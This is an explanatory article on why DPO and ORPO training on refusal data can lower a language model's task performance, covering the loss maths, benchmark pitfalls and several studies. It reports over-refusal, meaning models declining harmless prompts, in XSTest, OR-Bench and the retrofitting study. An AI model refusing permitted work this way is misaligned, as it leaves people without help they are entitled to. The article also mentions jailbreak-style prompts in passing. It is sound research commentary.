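# Why preference optimisation on refusal data can degrade a language model's task performance

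## What do DPO and ORPO do, and what is refusal data?

Without refusal training, a large language model will help with a harmful request about as readily as with a harmless one, so developers usually train it to decline harmful requests. They often do this with pairs of responses, one that they want and one that they don't. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) are two common methods for training on such pairs.

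After this stage, a model can do worse at tasks unrelated to harm, such as school maths, factual questions or the task its developer had tuned it for. Researchers call the loss of general ability from any kind of safety training the "safety tax". In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained open models from eight families on safety preferences. DPO made the models hard to misuse, but it also made them refuse needlessly more often and give poorer answers.

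When people say refusal training "made the model worse", they can mean three different things. The model may have lost a skill, so that it attempts a sum and gets it wrong. It may decline harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Or it may fail to refuse harmful requests, sometimes more often than before the training. A single benchmark score can mix these outcomes up, so the measures need as much care as the methods.

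### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in view. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write it as

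$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. For a response of a hundred tokens the product becomes tiny, so researchers add the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The three-token response has a log-probability of about −1.02, and values closer to zero mean more likely responses. Because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, training that makes one response less likely always makes some other response more likely.

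Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training that raises the probability of given example responses, token by token. Its loss, the number that training is designed to reduce, is the negative log-probability of the example, so the three-token response above has a loss of 1.02. SFT contains no example of what to avoid, so it can also raise the probability of bad responses. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses from a dialogue dataset. The log-probability of the dispreferred responses, which the model never saw in training, rose along with that of the preferred ones, because SFT had moved the model towards dialogue in general.

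Training usually begins with pretraining on a very large body of text. Instruction tuning follows, an SFT stage in which the model learns to answer requests. A developer who wants the model for a particular job then tunes it on examples of that job, and refusal training comes last. This order is conventional, but it can vary. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines adding safety data during pretraining, and many developers start from a released model that already refuses many requests. When refusal training comes last, no later stage repairs any abilities it disrupts.

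### The DPO loss

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure, developers first train a reward model, which gives each response a score $r$. They then train the language model to maximise $r$ minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probability distribution is from the starting model's.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to this problem. The best model gives each response its old probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solving for $r$ gives β times the logarithm of new probability over old, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When one compares two responses to the same prompt, that last term cancels. The separate reward model then becomes unnecessary, and what remains is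 a loss that needs only four log-probabilities:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

$$\Delta_w = \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

$$\Delta_l = \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The prompt $x$ and its two responses form a preference pair, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy, usually of the model just before DPO. Each Δ is the log-probability that $\pi_\theta$ gives a response minus the log-probability that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that the developer picks. Training reduces the average of this loss over all pairs.

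At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both differences equal 0. Since σ(0) = 1/2, the loss is −ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.693, for every pair and every β. If a run starts well away from 0.693, the model and the reference differ, which usually points to a fault in the set-up.

Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −40 to −38 and lowers that of the rejected response from −35 to −45. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 10, a difference of 12. With β at 0.1, the loss is −ln σ(0.1 × 12), or about 0.26. The loss started at 0.693, as it does for every pair, even though the rejected response was initially more likely, because the loss depends only on how the log-probabilities change relative to the reference.

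β determines how wide the gap must grow before the loss flattens out. To bring the loss down to about 0.05 takes a gap of 30 when β is 0.1 but only 6 when β is 0.5, so a larger β should keep the model nearer to its reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. In practice the control is loose. When Cherednichenko and Klypa varied β on Llama 3.1, the drift from the reference did not follow it predictably, and at 0.01 the quality of the model's output collapsed.

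Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the original penalty, which keeps the language model close to the reference model. First, a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, so the language model should not move far from such text. Second, without a constraint the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. DPO has no separate penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint is implicit in the reference model's place in the loss.

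The reference also affects how much each pair changes the model during training. A pair has a strong effect when the model favours the rejected response more than the reference does, and the effect fades once the model favours the chosen response much more than the reference does. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler objective without this weighting, which raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. On summarisation prompts, the resulting model did little but repeat the word "when".

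This protection is limited because the reference model enters the loss only through the two responses in each training pair. If no pair contains a maths problem, no term in the loss compares how the new model and the reference model handle maths, so any protection for maths is indirect.

Hong and colleagues proposed ORPO, which trains on the same kind of pairs. Its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen response plus a term that raises the odds of that response relative to the odds of the rejected one. ORPO needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage beforehand.

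### What the pairs in refusal data look like

Refusal data consists of training examples in which the desired response to a harmful request is to decline. Some datasets also include harmless requests. Despite the name, the pairs in these datasets vary in kind.

The simplest kind of pair contains a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. For example, someone asks how to read a flatmate's private messages without the flatmate noticing. The chosen response declines and suggests talking to the flatmate instead, while the rejected response explains where people tend to write down their passwords. The responses differ almost from the first word, and also in what they do for the person asking.

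Another kind of pair contains two refusals. For example, a user asks for a forged doctor's note to get out of work. The chosen response is "I can't write a false medical note, since your employer would rely on it, but I can help you ask for a day off", and the rejected response is "I can't help with that." *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates refusals into the refusal statement and the rationale. Both responses contain the statement, but only the chosen one contains a rationale, so the pair provides information only about how to refuse, not about whether to refuse.

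A dataset can contain many such pairs unintentionally. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and sampled two responses to each from the model they meant to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They treated refusals as preferable and used a reward model to break ties. Since the two models in the study, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most of the prompts, both responses were refusals in over 70% of cases. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) notes more generally that alignment datasets typically ensure only that the chosen response is more benign than the rejected one. A chosen response therefore need not be a refusal, or even entirely harmless.

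Developers who worry about over-refusal can add pairs that set a helpful answer against a needless refusal. For example, if someone asks how to shoot a portrait in poor light, the chosen response gives advice on lenses and shutter speeds, and the rejected one declines to discuss shooting people. Training on this pair lowers the probability of the same kind of sentence that the flatmate pair makes more likely, and only the prompt distinguishes the two cases. A dataset without such pairs contains no direct evidence of where refusals should stop.

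### How researchers measure the effects

Task performance means accuracy or quality on ordinary work, either the job the developer tuned the model for or general benchmarks. Performance on the two may not rise and fall together. The same benchmark can be used for either purpose. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tuned models on GSM8K and then measured accuracy on it, so GSM8K was the task. Other work uses it to check a skill that was not being trained.

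GSM8K contains 8,500 school maths word problems and comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Its test set has 1,319 problems, so a model that gets 75% right has a sampling error of about 1.2 percentage points, and a one-point difference could easily be chance. MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is the usual benchmark for knowledge. It covers 57 subjects, from the humanities to the hard sciences. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), the MMLU test set has about 14,000 questions with four options each, so guessing scores around 25%.

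The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. Many papers instead report an attack success rate, the percentage of malicious prompts that yield unsafe output, often using prompts worded to get round the model's refusals. Neither figure is sufficient on its own, because a model that writes nonsense also gives no harmful help. After the collapse at β = 0.01, Cherednichenko and Klypa no longer regarded the attack success rate as informative about safety.

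Measuring over-refusal requires harmless prompts that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten prompts of this kind, such as a question about ways of killing time at an airport, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Annotators sorted the responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which the model both declines and answers. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6% when it had its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). Without the system prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. These rates don't measure how well the model answers, because annotators counted any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate.

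Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, used language models to build a much larger set. One model rewrote toxic prompts into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and three others voted on whether the results were safe. The full set has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of around 1,000. The researchers added 600 toxic prompts to catch models that comply with everything. They searched for stock phrases to find refusals in the full set and used GPT-4 as a judge on the smaller sets. The two methods differed by 2.4% on one model and 1.2% on another. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

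Cui and colleagues also regard XSTest as too easy for newer models, and later results support this. After standard DPO on safety data, three models in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) refused between 0 and 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a model trained on 465 safety pairs refused about 41% of the prompts in a benign benchmark and about 85% of those in a toxic one. These last two figures are for the trained model only, so they do not show that the training caused the refusals. But a near-zero refusal rate on XSTest is weak evidence that a model does not over-refuse.

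The remaining measure is the change in the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the training data from before to after training. The DPO loss doesn't show this change because it depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. In the worked example above, the loss would also have been 0.26 if the chosen response's log-probability had fallen from −40 to −45 and the rejected one's from −35 to −52. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses while the loss also falls.

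### Why a lower score need not mean a lost skill

A benchmark program measures a model's skill only through its output. It extracts something that looks like an answer and compares it with the key. It marks refusals as wrong, along with correct answers in a format it cannot parse.

Refusals do turn up in ordinary-looking tests. *SafeLawBench* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions on law and safety, found that models sometimes declined to pick an option, and accuracy was lower in the category where they did so frequently. A common shortcut for scoring MMLU hides refusals. It ignores the text of the response and records whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most likely as its first token, even when the model would have gone on to refuse. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this shortcut badly misrepresents what instruction-tuned models write, and raised particular doubts about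 its use on sensitive topics, where refusal is likely. In *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by the text of its answers, while Mistral-7B scored about 53% either way.

Maths scores also depend on how answers are extracted and how long responses can be. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) generated one set of GSM8K answers and scored it with three extraction rules. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. With the same model and a limit of 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses were cut off and accuracy was 51.55%, compared with 93.18% at a limit of 1,024 tokens. Refusal training could plausibly change how long a model's answers are or how they end without affecting its arithmetic, and a strict scoring program would then give it a lower score that looks like a loss of ability.

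Format failures can still matter, because another program may need to read the model's output. *zip2zip++* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.37 on GSM8K when its answers had to follow the prescribed template and 0.75 under a flexible rule, but it also notes that keeping to a template is part of following instructions. Flexible rules can also give wrong scores. A rule that takes the last number in the response marked down a larger model that had answered correctly and then continued into an unrelated problem.

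One way to test which explanation holds is to change the question format. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially reported a 3.0-point deficit in common-sense reasoning in all twelve of its fine-tuned variants. When the models were asked to answer the same 300 questions with only a letter, they scored 1.7 points ahead, and the paper withdrew the claim. The letter-only format did not work for logic questions, because even the untuned model scored below chance.

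The more direct check is to sort the outputs into refusals, unreadable answers and readable attempts. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before refusal training and 60 after it, and the later outputs include six refusals and three answers that the program could not read. The model got 66% of the 91 readable attempts right, which suggests that less than half of the ten-point drop is lost skill. This estimate assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the rest. If the model tends to refuse questions it would have got wrong anyway, accuracy on the attempted questions overstates its remaining skill.

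## How much task performance is lost in practice?

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues made the closest controlled comparison of these methods. They repaired chat models with damaged safety training by training them on safety preference data, using DPO, ORPO or supervised methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the average of four general benchmarks by about 8 points out of 100, and ORPO by between 5 and 6. The same training made little difference on Gemma-2-9B. Other experiments range from no clear loss to a loss of 31 points. The largest loss came from SFT, which uses no rejected responses.

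*SAVeR²* (2026) measures the safety tax for reasoning models as performance just before safety training minus performance after it, or zero if performance did not fall. The same calculation works for any benchmark, although the result depends on what the model could do at the start.

### Repairing damaged models

Zhang and colleagues tested every repair method on six damaged versions of each model, giving six runs per model and dataset. Their main dataset was 950 pairs sampled from safe-rlhf, 50 from each of 19 categories of harm. The second was 500 pairs sampled from hh-rlhf. The supervised methods trained only on the safer response in each pair. DPO used the damaged version as its reference model.

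They measure general ability, which they call utility, as the average accuracy (from 0 to 100) on MMLU, GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) and PIQA (common sense about physical objects).

The four supervised methods all freeze the original model and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The best known is LoRA, which adds pairs of small matrices. DPO and ORPO also trained LoRA adapters of the same size in this study, so comparing them with SFT on a LoRA adapter changes the loss but not the trainable part of the model.

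Zhang and colleagues published the change in utility for every run. This table shows the average over the six versions, with the worst and best runs in brackets.

| Model and repair data | SFT (LoRA) | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, safe-rlhf | −2.5 (−5.1 to +1.6) | −7.9 (−11.9 to −4.0) | −5.5 (−8.4 to −3.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hh-rlhf | −14.3 (−21.7 to −10.8) | −5.9 (−13.0 to 0.0) | −3.1 (−6.8 to +0.3) |
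| Gemma-2-9B, safe-rlhf | −2.9 (−5.0 to +0.1) | −1.1 (−6.1 to +2.1) | −0.1 (−4.0 to +1.6) |
| Gemma-2-9B, hh-rlhf | −0.9 (−3.5 to +0.9) | −1.0 (−3.5 to +1.0) | +1.5 (−2.1 to +4.5) |

DPO lowered average utility more than ORPO in all four rows. SFT's rank varied: with safe-rlhf, it lowered Llama's utility the least of the three methods, but with hh-rlhf it caused by far the largest loss. The type of adapter also mattered. With safe-rlhf, two of the other supervised methods, AdaLoRA and IA3, did not change Llama's average utility.

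The training settings explain some of this uncertainty. Every method used five epochs, or passes through the data. DPO and ORPO shared a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 3 × 10⁻⁵, whereas LoRA SFT used 2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly seven times higher. DPO and ORPO can therefore be compared fairly directly, although the same rate may not suit both losses equally well. Differences between SFT and either of them could come from the loss or the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues otherwise used their software's default settings, and they do not report β or the number of training steps.

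The starting point also affects the comparison with SFT. Two of the damaged Llama versions began with a utility of 67.7 and 68.8, well below the undamaged model's 76.4, while the other four began between 76.2 and 77.5. SFT on safe-rlhf raised the weakest version by 1.6 points and barely changed the next, perhaps because it restored something the damage had removed. Without these two, the average loss is 4.1 points for SFT, 6.5 for ORPO and 7.8 for DPO. DPO still lowers utility the most, but the gap between SFT and the preference methods is smaller than it is across all six versions. These four versions are probably the better guide for a developer whose model starts with its utility intact.

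#### What the average leaves out

An average loss of 7.9 points over four benchmarks could be about 8 points on each, or more than 30 on one and none on the others. Zhang and colleagues give no separate scores for the repaired models, so we can't tell whether maths, knowledge, reading or common sense fell most. In the worst run, SFT on hh-rlhf lowered a Llama version's score from 77.52 to 55.78. The researchers attribute such drops to a weaker ability to follow instructions, having found earlier that Llama often strayed from the required answer format after LoRA training. Some of the 14-point loss may therefore come from formatting errors. Zhang and colleagues offer no similar analysis for DPO.

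The maths score is probably noisier than it looks. Every GSM8K score that Zhang and colleagues print is a whole number of sixty-fourths, which strongly suggests that they tested on only 64 of the 1,319 problems, though they don't mention using a subset. For example, the undamaged Llama scored 75.00% (48 out of 64) and the undamaged Gemma scored 76.56% (49 out of 64). One problem would then move the four-benchmark average by 0.4 points, and GSM8K alone would give that average a sampling error of about 1.4 points. Most of the differences on Gemma are too small to distinguish from noise. DPO's loss on Llama is harder to attribute to noise, because with safe-rlhf it appeared in all six runs and was always at least 4 points.

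#### Utility and safety did not move together

Zhang and colleagues also asked each model 1,900 unsafe questions and had three judge models vote on whether each response was unsafe. DPO with safe-rlhf brought the rate of unsafe responses close to zero in four of the six Llama versions and barely changed it in the other two. The average loss of utility was nearly the same in both groups, at 7.8 and 7.9 points. Two versions are too few for a firm conclusion, but these runs suggest that a model can lose utility without becoming safer.

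On Gemma, a developer who checked only the benchmarks would also have missed a loss of safety. ORPO on safe-rlhf left average utility unchanged, but in five of the six versions it raised the rate of unsafe responses by 19 to 40 percentage points. Before the repair, these five versions still declined most unsafe questions. SFT with LoRA raised the rate in the same five by 9 to 25 points, while DPO changed it by no more than 3. One possible reason is that SFT and ORPO train the model to imitate the chosen responses, which in these datasets are safer than the rejected ones but not always refusals. Imitating them could make a model that previously refused outright less safe.

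The study did not measure over-refusal. It covers only two models, both of 8 to 9 billion parameters, although Cherednichenko and Klypa also saw poorer answers after DPO in a wider range of models. Above all, nobody had tuned these models for an ordinary task beforehand. The 8-point loss on Llama is a loss of general ability in a damaged chat model, and may not match the loss in a model tuned to, say, summarise contracts.

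### Adding safety DPO to intact models

Developers more often start from a model with its safety training intact. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, added a round of DPO to four such released models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Their makers had already used DPO on them.

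For each model, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues collected harmful requests that the model had answered unsafely, many of them worded to get round refusals. They paired each unsafe answer, as the rejected response, with a safe answer to the same request from another model, as the chosen response. They preferred Mistral 7B for the safe answers because its answers were more elaborate. Each model had between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs. The training reduced the success rate of attacks by between 10% and 30%, and for most models, most of the reduction came from the first 2,000 pairs.

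Two sets of tests measured the side effects. Scores barely changed for any of the four models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks treated here as multiple choice. The other test was a version of MMLU in which the model writes its answer. It was scored with ROUGE, which counts the words and short phrases that a response shares with the correct answer. Llama 70B's score fell sharply on this test, but the other models' scores did not.

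With close to 4,000 training pairs, the same model's refusal rate on OR-Bench's suspicious-sounding but harmless prompts also rose above 20%. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that refusals may explain the drop in ROUGE, which is plausible because a refusal shares few words with the answer to an exam question. But MMLU's questions are not written to sound suspicious, so the refusals on OR-Bench do not prove that the model refused MMLU questions too. ROUGE also falls when a model gives a correct answer in different words, and training on another model's prose could easily change its wording. Counting the refusals among the MMLU answers would show how much of the drop they account for.

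Llama 70B was also at a disadvantage because the two large models were trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate for the small ones, and with larger batches. Qwen 72B kept its scores under the same settings, so the learning rate cannot fully explain Llama 70B's losses, but the different settings mean that comparing the large and small models does not isolate the effect of size. All these rates are also far below the 3 × 10⁻⁵ that Zhang and colleagues used for DPO. The rates are not directly comparable, because adapters are normally trained at higher rates than full models. Still, the lower rates may help explain why Llama 8B lost several points in one study and almost nothing in the other.

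Training on more data led to larger losses in task performance. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained Llama 8B and Qwen 72B on sets of 10,000 to 100,000 pairs, adding pairs from other safety datasets to reach those sizes.

- Llama 8B did significantly worse at once on the written version of MMLU but stayed fairly stable on the multiple-choice suite. At 50,000 pairs it refused up to 35% of the prompts in the full OR-Bench set and 70% of those in the hard subset.
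- Qwen 72B did not refuse more often even with the largest sets. With 100,000 pairs, its score on the multiple-choice suite fell by around 10% of its original value.

One study concludes that losses appear with 10,000 or more preference pairs, and that the threshold varies between models. It can be lower, since Llama 70B lost performance with fewer than 4,000 pairs in the same study. Qwen 72B's benchmark performance fell without a rise in refusals on OR-Bench, so over-refusal is not a good explanation for every drop.

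### An older comparison of eleven losses

In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) tried DPO, ORPO and nine other losses on Falcon 11B, a 2024 model. Their dataset was much larger than the other two, with 47,077 pairs of responses, one safer than the other.

DPO raised the share of safe responses on ALERT, a set of harmful prompts, from 64.4% to 99.3%. General ability hardly changed, with the average score over the six benchmarks of the same leaderboard falling from 0.298 to 0.293 on a scale from 0 to 1. Alami and colleagues report that the loss was greatest in maths, but their figures are weak evidence for that because the model could solve very few maths problems to begin with. Its score on the MATH benchmark was 0.012 before the training and 0.004 after DPO.

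The clearest drop in these results is on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey instructions that a program can check. IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses, lowered the score from 0.387 to 0.274, while DPO lowered it only to 0.373. With another loss, noise contrastive alignment, the model scored slightly higher than the original on five of the six benchmarks and still gave safe responses to 98.0% of the ALERT prompts. Choosing a loss by its effect on general ability therefore seems reasonable, at least for this model.

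Alami and colleagues also trained a model with ORPO, but these general scores don't include it. That model scored 66.4% for safety on ALERT, only 2 points above the original model. Because the training barely improved safety, even unchanged general scores would have shown little about how much task performance is lost when refusal training works.

These results are hard to reconcile with the definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which says that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. The survey draws partly on an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, who found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Losses are common, but Falcon kept most of its scores after DPO on tens of thousands of pairs.

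The choice of test may account for some of the disagreement. Multiple-choice scores stayed nearly flat for Falcon and for the four models in the retrofitting study, while the large drops appeared on tests that required written answers. Picking the right option from a list is easier than producing a complete answer in the expected form, so a stable multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a product that writes text will perform as well as before.

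### Refusal training without rejected responses

Severe losses can occur even without the downward push that DPO and ORPO apply to the rejected response. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report such a loss in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They trained the models to refuse harmful questions by SFT alone.

Huang and colleagues' main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by tuning the general chat model Qwen-32B-instruct on worked reasoning examples. Huang and colleagues then trained all its weights for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples, once with each of two datasets. DirectRefusal examples contain a short, fixed passage of thought followed immediately by a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought about the harmful question. The tests were AIME24 (competition maths), GPQA (science questions at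 PhD level) and MATH500 (500 maths problems). The last column is the percentage of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| Then SFT on DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
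| Then SFT on SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Reasoning training had raised the model's average score by 22.6 points. SFT on DirectRefusal then lowered it by 30.9, leaving it 8.3 points below where it was before reasoning training. On MATH500, the model went from solving more than 90% of the problems to solving fewer than half, a drop too large to be explained by sampling error.

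The 7.1-point loss with SafeChain is less certain. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems. The 4.2-point loss on MATH500 is a little more than twice its sampling error. Huang and colleagues point out that the SafeChain paper reported improvements on some reasoning benchmarks, and the two results may differ partly by chance.

Two other reasoning models built on the same base model also lost accuracy on GPQA. After training on DirectRefusal, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15.2 points, which returned it exactly to the base model's score, and LIMO-32B lost 14.6 points. After training on SafeChain, they lost 1.0 and 8.1 points respectively. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the DeepSeek model lost so little with SafeChain because the SafeChain text came from a larger model of the same family and so resembled its own output.

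DirectRefusal fits the reported trade-off between safety and reasoning, since it reduced harmful answers the most and also lowered accuracy the most. The result for LIMO-32B after SafeChain training fits poorly, because the model scored 8.1 points lower on GPQA and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The DirectRefusal results may not be typical of SFT on refusals, because its examples all contain the same short passage of thought. A model trained on that passage 5,000 times may stop thinking early on every question, including maths questions. The accuracy scores alone do not show whether the model reasoned badly, stopped too soon or refused. The passage's short length may not be the decisive factor. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a later study in which shorter chains of thought in the safety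 data gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. The two findings are compatible if the harm in DirectRefusal comes from repeating one fixed passage, but Huang and colleagues did not vary length and repetition separately.

A drop in task performance after DPO does not by itself show that the preference loss caused it. The refusals in the data, the learning rate or the amount of further training could also cause a drop. Isolating the effect of the loss requires a control model trained by SFT on the same chosen responses with comparable settings. Zhang and colleagues come closest to this, and their control did better than the DPO model with one dataset and much worse with the other.

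### Retesting a task the model was tuned for

A developer who tunes a model for a task and then adds refusal training may find that the model does the task less well. Huang and colleagues follow that sequence, with reasoning as the task, but they use SFT for the refusals. The other three studies use preference optimisation, but on general chat models. None of the four tunes a model on an ordinary task, applies DPO or ORPO to refusal pairs both with and without a supervised warm-up, and then retests that task.

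Such an experiment could be small. It could train copies of one GSM8K-tuned model on the same refusal pairs, some with DPO or ORPO directly, some with a warm-up first, and one with SFT alone. Another copy should train for the same number of steps on harmless text, to show how much GSM8K performance drops under any additional training. On the full GSM8K test, losses of 8 points would be clear, but differences of 1 or 2 points between methods would be close to the sampling error and would require repeated runs.

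The copies would also need to be compared at similar rates of harmful responses. Otherwise the method that changes the model least would look best, as may have happened with ORPO on Falcon. Sorting the outputs as described earlier would then show how much of each drop in performance came from lost skill.

Without that experiment, losses on general benchmarks only roughly indicate how much a tuned skill would degrade. A recently learned skill may be easier to lose than general knowledge. All three of Huang and colleagues' reasoning models lost at least as much on GPQA after DirectRefusal as they had gained from reasoning training. But their refusal dataset was very narrow, and performance might drop much less on a task that needs only short answers.

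## Why can DPO lower the probability of the answers it is meant to favour?

Developers use DPO to make a model more likely to give the chosen response and less likely to give the rejected one. In practice, the probability of both often falls. This could be one reason models do worse after DPO, but to show that, researchers would have to link the drop in probability on refusals to a loss of skill on other tasks.

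### A loss that depends only on a difference

Suppose a model has two refusals it might give to a harmful request. Before training, it gives the chosen refusal with probability 0.60 and the rejected refusal with probability 0.30. The remaining 0.10 covers every other response, including harmful ones. The table shows two ways training could change these probabilities.

| | Chosen refusal | Rejected refusal | Everything else | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
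|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.616 |
| Outcome B | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.616 |

In outcome A, the log-probability of the chosen refusal changes by ln(0.30/0.60), or −0.69, and that of the rejected refusal by ln(0.03/0.30), or −2.30. The gap between them therefore widens by 1.61, which becomes 0.161 when multiplied by β. The loss, −ln σ(0.161), is about 0.616. It has fallen even though the model is now half as likely to give the chosen refusal.

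Outcome B is what a developer would want, but its loss is exactly the same as outcome A's. In both cases the chosen refusal went from twice as likely as the rejected one to ten times as likely, and the loss depends only on that change. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, DPO does not directly constrain the absolute probabilities or how probability spreads over other outputs. The 0.67 in outcome A could consist entirely of other polite refusals or entirely of harmful answers without changing the loss.

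In this example, the log-probability of the chosen refusal can rise by at most 0.51, because a probability cannot exceed 1, while that of the rejected refusal can fall without limit. Nearly all of the gap of 30 that brings the loss down to 0.05 would therefore have to come from making the rejected refusal trillions of times less likely. This asymmetry matters less for a long response with a log-probability of −40, which has far more room to rise.

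This shows only that the loss permits outcome A. Whether training leads to A or B depends on how each step changes the model.

### What a single training step does

The gradient of a log-probability is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, giving how fast the log-probability changes as that parameter changes. Call the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses $g_w$ and $g_l$. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what a small step does to each response:

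$$\text{change in } \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big)$$

$$\text{change in } \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big)$$

Here $C$ is a positive number that combines the step size, β and a weight that shrinks as the gap grows. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ is the squared length of $g_w$.

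In the first line, directly raising the probability of the chosen response adds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, while lowering that of the rejected response subtracts the inner product, because the same parameters produce both responses. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling "gradient entanglement".

Suppose the squared length of the gradient is 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one. If the inner product of the two gradients is 1, the chosen log-probability rises by 3C and the rejected one falls by 8C, so the gap widens by 11C. If the inner product is 5, the chosen one falls by C and the rejected one by 4C, so the gap widens by 3C. To first order, the gap can never narrow, because its change is C times the squared length of $g_w - g_l$.

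If the rejected response had the shorter gradient instead, a large inner product would make both responses more likely. This is a separate danger for refusal training, since a harmful rejected response could become more probable while the loss improves. In one pair of runs on a summarisation dataset, Yuan and colleagues found that both log-probabilities trended upwards on Mistral 7B and downwards on Llama-3 8B. They also found that the rejected response often had the longer gradient, which favours a fall in both probabilities, and that both tended to fall under DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency of DPO to take both probabilities to zero, but this does not happen in every run.

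#### Why shared wording matters

Two responses to the same prompt often share words, which tends to align their gradients. Yuan and colleagues analysed a pair that differs in a single token somewhere in the middle.

1. Before that token, the responses and their contexts are identical. The upward and downward pushes cancel, and nothing changes.
2. At the differing token, the chosen word becomes more likely.
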